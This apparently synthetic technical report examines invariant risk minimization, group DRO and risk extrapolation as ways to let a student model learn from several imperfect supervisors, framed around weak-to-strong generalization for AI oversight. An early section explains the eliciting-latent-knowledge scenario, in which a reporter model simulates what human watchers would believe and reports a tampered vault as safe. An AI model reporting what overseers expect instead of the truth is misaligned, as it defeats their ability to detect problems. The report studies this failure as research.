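# Invariant risk minimization and group robustness across multiple weak supervisors

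## Why one would treat each weak supervisor as a separate environment

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples, and the labels are often partly wrong. For example, a tired annotator might misread a question, or a language model that grades answers might favour the longer one. A person or model that labels training data for a more capable model is a *weak supervisor*, and the more capable model is the *student*. *Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor whose labels it trained on. People who work on AI safety care about this outcome because they expect humans to become the weak supervisors. For example, people will have to tell a system which of its programs are acceptable, even when those programs contain a million lines of intricate code that nobody can properly check.

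Weak labels usually come from more than one source. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) lists models of different sizes, heuristic labelling rules, language-model judges and human experts, all of which may label data for the same student. The simplest approach is to pool all the labels and minimize the average loss, which is called *pooled training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM). The alternative is to keep track of which supervisor gave each label and look for a student that fits all the supervisors equally well, or in the same way. The hope is that this student will learn the truth common to all the supervisors rather than their individual errors. Whether it does depends largely on how much error the supervisors share.

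### Learning the truth or learning the supervisor

Suppose a supervisor labels a thousand items, all correctly. A predictor that outputs the truth fits these labels perfectly, and so does one that outputs whatever the supervisor would answer. The two predictors differ only on items the supervisor would get wrong.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this contrast with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. One model inside the system predicts what the camera will show, and the people want to add a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train the reporter on situations simple enough for humans to answer with confidence. One reporter that fits those answers is a direct translator, which puts the predictor's internal picture of the room into human terms. Another is a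 human simulator, which works out what a person who saw the same video would believe. If a thief tampers with the camera, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that all is well. For supervisors in general, human or machine, the corresponding terms are *truthful predictor* and *supervisor simulator*.

When labels have no errors, a truthful student and one that simulates the supervisor have the same loss, and it is not obvious which one training would find. Christiano and colleagues point out that labels with errors favor the simulator, because it reproduces the errors and so has the lower loss. If a supervisor gives yes-or-no labels and is right on 80% of items, a truthful student matches 80% of the labels, while a perfect simulator matches all of them.

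A student can beat its supervisor partly because some of the supervisor's errors are hard to predict. The forum post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares the student to a pupil with a textbook full of typos. The pupil cannot guess where the next typo will fall, and so learns roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. But the post also argues that with enough data and a large enough gap in ability, the student learns the pattern of the typos too.

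### The first experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested the question experimentally at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using small language models in place of human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger model on those weak labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to get a performance ceiling for comparison. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, a set of chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which here means predicting which chatbot reply people prefer.

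Their measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

PGR is 0 for a student no better than its supervisor and 1 for a student that matches the ceiling. In a side experiment on images, the supervisor (AlexNet, an old image classifier) had 56.6% accuracy, the student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of about 0.42.

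Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model of roughly GPT-2's level. On chess, recovery was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, it was usually around 10%. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak label, raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when supervisor and student differed most in size, though it did not help on every dataset.

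The students also copied mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured the rate at which student and supervisor gave the same answer, and it was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. That can only happen if the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors, because a student that was always right would agree with the supervisor only when the supervisor was right. Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues were wary of taking much reassurance from this. Their students had no special training in predicting small language models, whereas future models that learn from human text will probably be very good at predicting human judgements.

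How much a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on the kind of error as well as the amount. In a smaller test, Burns and colleagues built supervisors from a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce every supervisor error. The student gained little over these supervisors, but it did far better than its labels when the errors were random flips that gave the same accuracy. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) derive a similar difference for a linear model in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. A student trained on a biased supervisor's labels inherits part of the bias, and pulling the student back towards its pretrained state reduces that bias only by adding the pretrained model's own. Purely random noise leaves the ordinary least-squares fit unbiased, though less efficient than a fit to correct labels. In their illustration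 of inherited errors, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on pirate-style answers from a much weaker model. It kept the pirate voice but failed to supply rhymes for "instruct", which the original model had done easily.

More recent methods score much higher on small models, but it is unclear how well they generalize. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat-preference task, while a team of AI agents searching for new methods reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' work produced no statistically significant improvement in a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

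### Cows, camels and environments

Nothing so far uses the fact that there may be several supervisors. Research on models that fail when conditions change suggests a way to use it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduces that problem with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a classifier can score well by relying on the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The landscape is a *spurious feature*, which means that it predicts the label in the training data but we shouldn't expect it to keep doing so in the same way.

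Now suppose the photographs come from two countries. In one, 80% of the cows stand on grass, and in the other 90% do. Each country is an *environment*, a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. The link between "cow" and grass is strong in both, so a classifier trained on the pooled photographs may well rely on it. But the strength of that link differs between the countries, while the link between "cow" and the animal's shape stays the same. This difference suggests which pattern is stable. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers habitually shuffle data from different environments together, which destroys this information.

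The idea that stability helps identify the right explanation predates invariant risk minimization. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced a method called invariant causal prediction. A model that predicts an outcome from its actual causes should generally remain accurate when someone intervenes on those causes or changes the surroundings, whereas a model built on mere correlates can go badly wrong. The method therefore takes data from several experimental settings and collects every model whose predictive accuracy stays the same across them. The paper shows that this collection includes the causal model with high probability.

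Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate stability with a numerical example. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments, but for $X_2$ alone it is 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ most of the weight (0.91 and 0.95) because it is the better predictor in these data. Pooled training would also rely mostly on $X_2$, so intervening on $X_2$ would ruin the predictions.

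Invariant causal prediction would not solve even this small problem. As Arjovsky and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a subset of variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment, and here the noise in $Y$ differs between environments. Searching over subsets becomes unmanageable when there are many variables. The method also assumes that the variables could sensibly appear in a causal graph, which pixels and the words of a text could not. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is their attempt to keep the principle of invariance without these requirements, by learning features for which the same classifier is the best choice in every environment.

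### Supervisors in the place of countries

The proposal is to treat each supervisor as a separate environment, like each country in the cow example. Suppose two models grade answers as right or wrong, and both are biased toward long answers, one more than the other. Length then corresponds to the grass, and correctness to the animal's shape. A student whose features must relate to both graders' labels in the same way should drop length and keep correctness.

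The analogy is loose in one important respect, because supervisors differ in the labels they give, sometimes on the same item, whereas the two countries differ in their photographs and the labels are right in both. "Invariant Risk Minimization" (Arjovsky et al.) ends with an imagined conversation in which one speaker argues that human annotation is close to a single process shared by all environments, so the relation between input and label stays the same and pooled training should do well. Several weak supervisors with different faults break that assumption, which creates differences between environments that an invariance method can use. It also creates a difficulty that is absent from the cow example. A careless supervisor's labels follow the truth less closely than a careful one's, so even the relation between the truth and the labels varies across supervisors.

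Suppose supervisors A and B answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, so both are wrong on 4% of the items. Suppose also that the student can predict every one of these errors from the input.

| Predictor | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Average agreement | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator of A | 100% | 68% | 84% | 80% |
| Truth | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
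| Truth, except where A and B are both wrong | 84% | 84% | 84% | 96% |

The simulator of A and the predictor in the bottom row have the same average agreement with the supervisors, although the first is right on 80% of the items and the second on 96%. Requiring equal fit to each supervisor rules out the simulator of A, which fits B badly, and this is the reason to treat the supervisors as separate environments. The requirement does not rule out the bottom-row predictor, which fits both supervisors equally and fits each of them better than the truth does. That predictor is a mild *consensus simulator*, meaning that it predicts what the supervisors would jointly answer. It is wrong on only 4% of the items in this example, but it would be less accurate if the supervisors' errors coincided more often than chance. If A and B made exactly the same mistakes, it would be identical to the simulator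 of A, and requiring equal fit would no longer exclude either one.

The proposal has no clear originator in work on AI supervision, though its parts have appeared in related work for some time. Burns and colleagues' list of known remedies for biased training data includes group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, and methods that reduce the variance of losses. They describe their own problem as an especially hard case of debiasing, because nobody knows the bias in advance. But their main experiments give each student only one supervisor. Li and Cai find that researchers who use several weak models combine them, weight them or route items among them, typically with hand-set or heuristic weights. Experiments that treat human annotators as separate domains are closer to the proposal.

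Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the approach would work. Theorems establish which errors an invariance method can remove, and under what assumptions. In controlled experiments, researchers plant a known error in the data and check whether the method finds it. Benchmarks on real data test the same methods on spurious features that nobody designed to be removable. Training runs with several supervisors come closest to the intended use. Direct measurements of how often supervisors, both language models and people, make the same mistake on the same item help indicate how large the problem in the table's bottom row is in practice.

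## How the three training methods work with supervisors as environments

Suppose $m$ supervisors label data for one student. Supervisor $e$ labels $n_e$ inputs, which gives a dataset of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an input (such as a question with a proposed answer) and $y$ is that supervisor's label for it. The student is a function $f$ that turns $x$ into a prediction, and a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how far the prediction is from the label. The student's *risk* on supervisor $e$ is its expected loss on that supervisor's data:

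$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Here $P_e$ is the joint distribution of inputs and labels for supervisor $e$. Pooled training minimizes the average loss over all $n$ labels, $\sum_e \frac{n_e}{n} R_e(f)$, so a supervisor who labels more has more influence. Invariant risk minimization, group DRO and risk extrapolation keep each supervisor's risk separate.

### What the student sees

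The loss uses the supervisor's identity, but the student doesn't receive it as input. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the same arrangement. Every training example comes with a group label, but the model can't take the label as input because it won't be available at test time. Supervisor identity must also be withheld because a student that received it could learn to simulate each supervisor separately and fit them all perfectly, and penalizing differences between supervisors would then have no effect.

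If all the supervisors label the same inputs, only the labels differ between environments. The student gives one prediction per input, so it cannot match two supervisors who disagree on that input. In pooled training with the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the best prediction for an input is the share of supervisors who answer yes. Two supervisors' risks can differ only because of inputs they label differently, since the student's loss on every other input is the same for both.

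If the supervisors label different inputs, the distribution of $x$ may also differ between them (*covariate shift*). For example, a human expert might get the hard questions and a small model the easy ones. The student's risk on the expert's data would then partly reflect how hard the questions are. Assigning inputs to supervisors at random avoids this problem and also keeps the student from inferring the supervisor from the input. If one supervisor labels all the chemistry questions, the student can learn that supervisor's mistakes about chemistry without contradicting anyone else's labels, and hiding the supervisor's name does little to prevent this.

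### Invariant risk minimization

IRM splits the student into two parts. A function $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. In a neural network, $w$ could be the last layer and $\Phi$ everything before it. Arjovsky and colleagues state the problem on two levels:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

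The symbol $\circ$ means that $w$ acts on the output of $\Phi$, and $\bar w$ is any classifier on the same features. The outer problem minimizes total risk. The inner problem requires $w$ to be the best classifier on those features for each supervisor separately. Refitting the last layer on supervisor A's labels alone, or on B's alone, should therefore not lower that supervisor's risk. If the features include answer length and A rewards length more than B does, the refitted layers will differ and the condition fails.

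For the common losses, the condition means that the average label given the features is the same for every supervisor, at feature values that occur in all their data. When supervisors label different inputs, their data may have no feature values in common, and the condition then requires nothing unless one also restricts the form of the classifier.

Solving this problem directly would mean refitting $m$ classifiers for every candidate $\Phi$. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty that a network could minimize by ordinary gradient descent. The obvious choice is the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier, but this turned out to behave badly. In their small regression example it jumps at exactly the invariant solution, and it shrinks towards zero as the scale of the spurious feature grows. They instead used the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$, which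 is zero when $w$ is already the best choice. They also noticed that $w$ and $\Phi$ are partly redundant, because doubling the features and halving the classifier leaves every prediction unchanged. So $w$ can be fixed in advance, and for linear models they proved that a single number, 1, is enough. The result is IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

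Now $\Phi$ is the whole student, and $w$ is a dummy scale that multiplies its output. The expression $\nabla_{w|w=1}$ is the derivative with respect to $w$ at $w = 1$, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is large if multiplying all the student's scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would make them fit some supervisor noticeably better.

For yes-or-no labels this derivative has a simple interpretation. Let $s$ be the student's score for "yes", let $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ be the probability that it implies, and let $y$ be 1 for yes and 0 for no. With the logistic loss, the derivative for one example is $s(\sigma(s)-y)$. A little algebra shows that this equals the loss minus the entropy of the student's prediction, where the entropy is the average loss that would result if the student's stated probability were correct. Averaged over supervisor $e$'s data, this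 gives

$$\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)=R_e(\Phi)-H_e(\Phi)$$

where $H_e$ is the average entropy on the inputs that $e$ labelled. So IRMv1 penalizes a student that is overconfident or underconfident with respect to any one supervisor's labels.

The penalty is easier to satisfy than the original condition. A student that outputs a score of zero for every input has no penalty, so only the risk term rules it out. *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-feature case in which IRMv1 relies more on the spurious feature than pooled training does, and another in which unequal noise in the inputs leads both IRMv1 and V-REx to the all-zero student.

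### Group DRO

Group DRO minimizes the largest of the risks:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{e}\ R_e(f_\theta)\;=\;\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e\,R_e(f_\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the student's parameters, and $q$ is a list of $m$ nonnegative weights that sum to 1 ($\Delta_m$ is the set of all such lists). The two forms are equal because the maximizing $q$ puts all its weight on the supervisor the student fits worst.

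A training run that jumped from one worst supervisor to the next would be unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues change the weights gradually. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Choose a supervisor $e$ at random and draw one example $(x,y)$ from that supervisor's data.
2. Multiply that supervisor's weight by an exponential of the loss, $q_e\leftarrow q_e\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y))$, then divide all the weights by their sum.
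3. Update the student with the new weight, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_e\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)$.

The step sizes $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ control how fast the weights and the student change, respectively. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gap to the best achievable worst-group loss after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the running time.

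In convex problems, group DRO has the same solution as pooled training with some fixed set of weights, so it amounts to counting some supervisors more than others. Neural network training isn't convex, and Sagawa and colleagues give a small counterexample where no fixed weights work. Arjovsky and colleagues had objected to robust methods on related grounds. In their regression example, the spurious variable gets a large coefficient however the two training environments are weighted.

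### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) allows the weights to be negative. Its minimax form, MM-REx, minimizes

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e c_e=1\\ c_e\ge c_{\min}}}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m} c_e R_e(f)\;=\;(1-m\,c_{\min})\,\max_e R_e(f)+c_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(f)$$

where $c_e$ is the weight on supervisor $e$ and $c_{\min}$ is the lowest weight allowed. Setting $c_{\min}=0$ gives group DRO. With a negative $c_{\min}$, every supervisor except the worst-fitted one gets a negative weight, and as $c_{\min}$ falls towards minus infinity the objective forces all the risks to be equal.

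Negative weights allow extrapolation beyond the real supervisors. Suppose supervisors A and B both favour long answers, B more strongly. Mixing their data with weights between 0 and 1 represents a supervisor whose bias lies between theirs. A weight of 1.5 on B and −0.5 on A represents a hypothetical supervisor more biased than either. A student that does well on both that supervisor's labels and the real ones can't rely much on length.

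The paper found a simpler version to be more stable and more effective in practice. This is V-REx, which adds the variance of the risks to their sum:

$$\min_f\ \ \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big)+\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(f)$$

This is pooled training when $\beta=0$ and each supervisor gives the same number of labels. When $\beta$ is very large, only equality of the risks matters. If $\beta$ is large enough, the method will reduce the variance by fitting the best-fitted supervisor less well.

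V-REx and IRMv1 look quite different, but with supervisors who all label the same inputs they penalize nearly the same thing. The entropy $H$ is then the same for everyone, and for yes-or-no labels with the logistic loss the IRMv1 penalty splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}\big(R_e-H\big)^2=m\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)+m\,(\bar R-H)^2$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk. The first part is V-REx's variance times $m$, and the second penalizes a student whose overall confidence is wrong. The two methods can differ more when supervisors label different inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tested both on image data in which the mix of inputs varied between environments along with the spurious feature, and V-REx did significantly better than IRM on all three versions. At the most severe levels of shift, IRM never beat chance in a random search over 340 settings.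 V-REx did so in between 2% and 24% of them, which is still not often.

### One training step with three supervisors

Suppose supervisors A, B and C have each labelled the same yes-or-no questions, and the student's losses on their labels are currently 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The pooled loss is the average, 0.6. The deviations from this average are −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, so the variance is $(0.04+0.01+0.09)/3\approx 0.047$.

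In this example, group DRO starts with equal weights and updates all three together rather than sampling one supervisor. With a step size of 1, the first update multiplies the weights by $e^{0.4}\approx1.49$, $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ and $e^{0.9}\approx2.46$. Dividing these multipliers by their sum gives weights of about 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44. The updates compound, so if the losses stayed the same for ten steps, C would have about 98% of the total weight.

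V-REx has no explicit weights, but its gradient implicitly weights each environment by $1+\frac{2\beta}{m}(R_e-\bar R)$, the derivative of the objective with respect to $R_e$. With $\beta=1$, the weights are 0.87 for A, 0.93 for B and 1.20 for C. When $\beta$ exceeds 7.5, A's weight becomes negative, and its term in the gradient pushes the model to fit A worse.

IRMv1 depends on the student's confidence as well as its losses. If the student is 80% confident in every answer, losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 mean that it agrees with A on 87% of the questions, with B on 80% and with C on 51%. Subtracting the entropy of an 80% prediction, 0.50, from each loss gives derivatives of −0.10, 0 and 0.40. The student is slightly underconfident for A, about right for B and far too confident for C. The penalty is the sum of their squares, about 0.17. With $\lambda=1$, the training step puts weights of 0.8,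 1.0 and 1.8 on the three losses and also pushes the student to be less confident overall.

The table gives these weights as shares that add up to 1.

| Method | A (loss 0.4) | B (loss 0.5) | C (loss 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Group DRO, after one weight update | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| V-REx, $\beta=1$ | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| V-REx, $\beta=10$ | −0.11 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
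| MM-REx, $c_{\min}=-1$ | −1.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda=1$ | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Every method except pooled training gives C's labels more influence on the student. This helps if those labels contain correct information that the student has not learned, but does harm if they are just noisy.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognised every digit would match only 75% of them. They then coloured each image red or green, with one colour for each label. Colour agreed with the label on 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but on only 10% in the test environment.

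A student that looks only at colour therefore scores 85% on average in training, ten points more than the best student that looks only at shape, and then fails the test. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a small network with each method ten times:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

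Without information about which feature was spurious, IRMv1 reached a test accuracy within about six points of that of a network given images without colour. The method lowered training accuracy by about 17 points.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* later ran the other methods on the same data. V-REx reached 68.7% on the test and MM-REx 66.1%, but group DRO reached only 22.3%. Group DRO failed because it minimizes the worst risk, which is lower for colour than for shape. A student that follows colour is right 80% of the time in its worse training environment, whereas one that follows shape is right 75% of the time in both. V-REx can favour shape, but only with a heavy penalty on variance. With the error rate as the loss, colour has risks of 0.2 and 0.1, and shape has a risk of 0.25 in each environment. The sum for colour is lower by 0.2 and its variance is 0.0025,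 so shape has the lower V-REx objective only when the penalty weight $\beta$ is above 80.

These results warrant caution. The paper on risk extrapolation notes that some of the accuracies came from settings tuned on the test set, and a developer with only weak labels could not do this tuning. The success also depends on how one builds the environments. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original IRM code to a different coloured version of MNIST. In one case, each label had two colours, in proportions of 60:40 in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than pooled training there, while a network trained on grey images performed well. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also reports failures of IRMv1 on variations of the original experiment.

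### Waterbirds

In the founding experiment for group DRO in large neural networks, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Sagawa and colleagues cut the birds out of their original pictures and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The four combinations of bird and background formed the groups, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. In both of these sets, Sagawa and colleagues placed each kind of bird equally often on land and water.

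They fine-tuned a ResNet50, a standard image network, and measured its accuracy on the worst of the four groups. Pooled training scored 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO with the usual settings raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds, but it gave no improvement on a second dataset, which involved recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group there.

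This happened because the network could memorize the training data. Once it fits every training image, the loss is close to zero in every group, so group DRO, which minimizes the largest group loss, has nothing left to improve. The failures appear only on new images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorization harder, either by penalizing large network weights much more strongly (10,000 times the default on Waterbirds) or by stopping after a single pass through the data.

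| Setting on Waterbirds | Pooled training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on network weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Regularization made pooled training worse on the rare group, because a network that can't fit every example tends to get the rare ones wrong, since they contribute least to the average loss. Group DRO lost less accuracy on that group. Sagawa and colleagues then added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant, because small groups are easier to overfit. This raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. Sampling all four groups equally often also worked well on Waterbirds (88.0%, against 91.4% for group DRO after a wider search over settings). But it did much worse on a language task, where its worst-group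 accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO.

Whether a student can memorize all the labels depends on which inputs each supervisor labels. If supervisors label the same inputs and disagree, no student can fit them all, so some loss always remains for the method to distribute among them. If they label different inputs, a large student can memorize every label. All the risks then fall to nearly zero, and so do their variance and the IRMv1 penalty. Strong regularization would probably matter for all three methods in that case.

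Group DRO also had an advantage on Waterbirds that it lacks with supervisors. The Waterbirds groups separate images where the background misleads from those where it helps, and defining them required knowing that the background was the problem. The groups don't have to be exact. On the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious attribute (gender) with a related one (wearing lipstick) and added four irrelevant ones, and worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups. But grouping items by supervisor mixes the two kinds together, because each supervisor labels many items where the bias and the truth agree and some where they don't. These groups are much closer to the environments of Colored MNIST, where group DRO failed.

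### When the labelling varies instead of the inputs

In both experiments the labels came from one source, whereas with supervisors as environments the labelling itself varies. Arjovsky and colleagues used the same labelling rule in every environment, with 25% of the labels flipped, and changed only how they coloured the images. Sagawa and colleagues took the label from the bird's species and changed the background.

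The theory behind these methods largely assumes that the relationship between the label and its causes stays fixed across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues count an environment as valid only if the expected label, given its causes, is the same as in every other environment. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a stricter condition that is a widely used default in this field, which is that the whole distribution of the label given its causes stays fixed. The paper notes that this condition can be relaxed to let the amount of noise differ. Supervisors who give numerical scores with unbiased errors would meet the relaxed condition, but those who give yes-or-no labels generally would not, because their expected label depends on their accuracy. If the right answer is yes, the expected label is 0.9 for a supervisor who is right 90% of the time and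 0.7 for one who is right 70% of the time. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that equal risks reveal the causes of the label, but the proof also assumes that environments differ through interventions on the inputs.

The direction of causation also differs. In Colored MNIST, colour is an effect of the label. A grader biased toward long answers sees the length before choosing a label, so length is one of the label's causes, just as correctness is. A method that searched for the causes of the graders' labels would be right to keep both. The only reason to drop length is that some graders give it more weight than others.

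## Which supervisor errors invariance can remove in theory

With numerical scores and squared loss, we can work out exactly what IRM keeps and drops. The derivation below is original to this report, but it needs only the IRMv1 condition and ordinary least squares.

### What IRM selects when everyone labels the same inputs

Suppose every answer has three features: how correct it is ($a$), how long it is ($b$) and how confident it sounds ($c$). The features are uncorrelated, and each has mean zero and variance 1. The right score is $a$, and each supervisor's score is a weighted sum of the features. The mean squared difference between two such scores is the sum of the squared differences in their weights, so a supervisor whose score is $a+0.5b+c$ has a mean squared error of $0.5^2+1^2=1.25$.

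Let $f$ be the student's score and $y_e$ the score from supervisor $e$.

1. The risk is $R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}[(f-y_e)^2]$. Multiplying $f$ by $w$ and differentiating at $w=1$ gives $2\,\mathbb{E}[f(f-y_e)]$. The IRMv1 condition sets this to zero for every supervisor, so $\mathbb{E}[f^2]=\mathbb{E}[f y_e]$.
2. The left side is the same for all supervisors, because they label the same inputs. So $\mathbb{E}[f(y_e-y_{e'})]=0$ for every pair, which means that the student's scores must be uncorrelated with every disagreement between supervisors.
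3. When the condition holds, the risk simplifies to $R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}[y_e^2]-\mathbb{E}[f^2]$. The student can't change the first term, so the lowest total risk goes to the student with the largest $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$.
4. Let $\bar y$ be the supervisors' average score, and let $g$ be what remains of it after a regression on their disagreements. Any $f$ that meets the condition has $\mathbb{E}[f^2]=\mathbb{E}[f\bar y]=\mathbb{E}[fg]$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$. The score $g$ meets the condition too and reaches this limit, so IRM selects $g$.

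IRM takes the supervisors' average answer and subtracts whatever their disagreements can linearly predict. For linear students, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that the condition in step 1 holds exactly when the student splits into features and a single classifier that is optimal for every environment. For nonlinear students, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that every predictor that meets the original IRM condition also meets this one, but some predictors meet this one and not the original. In the examples below, both conditions select the same student if the features are independent and normally distributed.

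| Scores from the two supervisors | Their errors | Pooled training (error) | IRM (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+0.5b+c$ and $a+1.5b+c$ | 1.25 and 3.25 | $a+b+c$ (2) | $a+c$ (1) |
| $a+b_1+c$ and $a+b_2+c$ | 2 and 2 | $a+0.5b_1+0.5b_2+c$ (1.5) | the same (1.5) |
| $a$ and $0.5a$ | 0 and 0.25 | $0.75a$ (0.06) | 0 (1) |
| $a+c$ and $0.5a+c$ | 1 and 1.25 | $0.75a+c$ (1.06) | $c$ (2) |

### Varying-strength, shared and private errors

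In the table's top row, both supervisors favour long answers, but one does so three times as strongly. This is a *varying-strength error*. Their disagreement is exactly $b$, so the condition forces the student's weight on $b$ to zero. The student then learns $a+c$, with an error of 1, which is lower than that of either supervisor or pooled training. IRM removes even the part of the length bias that the supervisors share, because a difference in strength is enough to rule out the whole feature. This result assumes an infinitely strong penalty. With a finite $\lambda$, the student keeps some weight on $b$, about $1/\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is large.

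Group DRO and V-REx do not remove $b$ in this example. The pooled student $a+b+c$ lies midway between the two supervisors and has a risk of 0.25 on each. Group DRO cannot lower the maximum risk any further, and V-REx has no variance to penalize. Equal risk is therefore weaker here than the IRMv1 condition. The two differ because the more biased supervisor's scores also have a larger spread, which affects the risk but not the gradient.

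The preference for confident answers, $c$, is a *shared error*. Both supervisors have it in the same direction and strength, so it never contributes to their disagreements, and IRM keeps it in full. The correct score $a$ also satisfies the condition, but IRM does not choose it because its risks, 1.25 and 3.25, add up to 4.5, while those of $a+c$ add up to 2.5. The labels would be the same if $a+c$ were the correct score, so they provide no evidence against $c$.

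*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph has a background and a photographer's signature. In both training environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. The signature "Irma" goes with cats 90% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other. Comparing the environments therefore rules out the signature but not the background. The paper also proves that a new environment adds no constraint if the label relates to the already selected features in the same way there. A tenth supervisor with the same bias toward confident answers would therefore not help to remove that bias. The paper proposes dividing the data more finely, so that photographs with the usual background fall into one environment and the exceptions into another. Doing the same for supervisors would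 require some kind of item on which the shared bias weakens or reverses.

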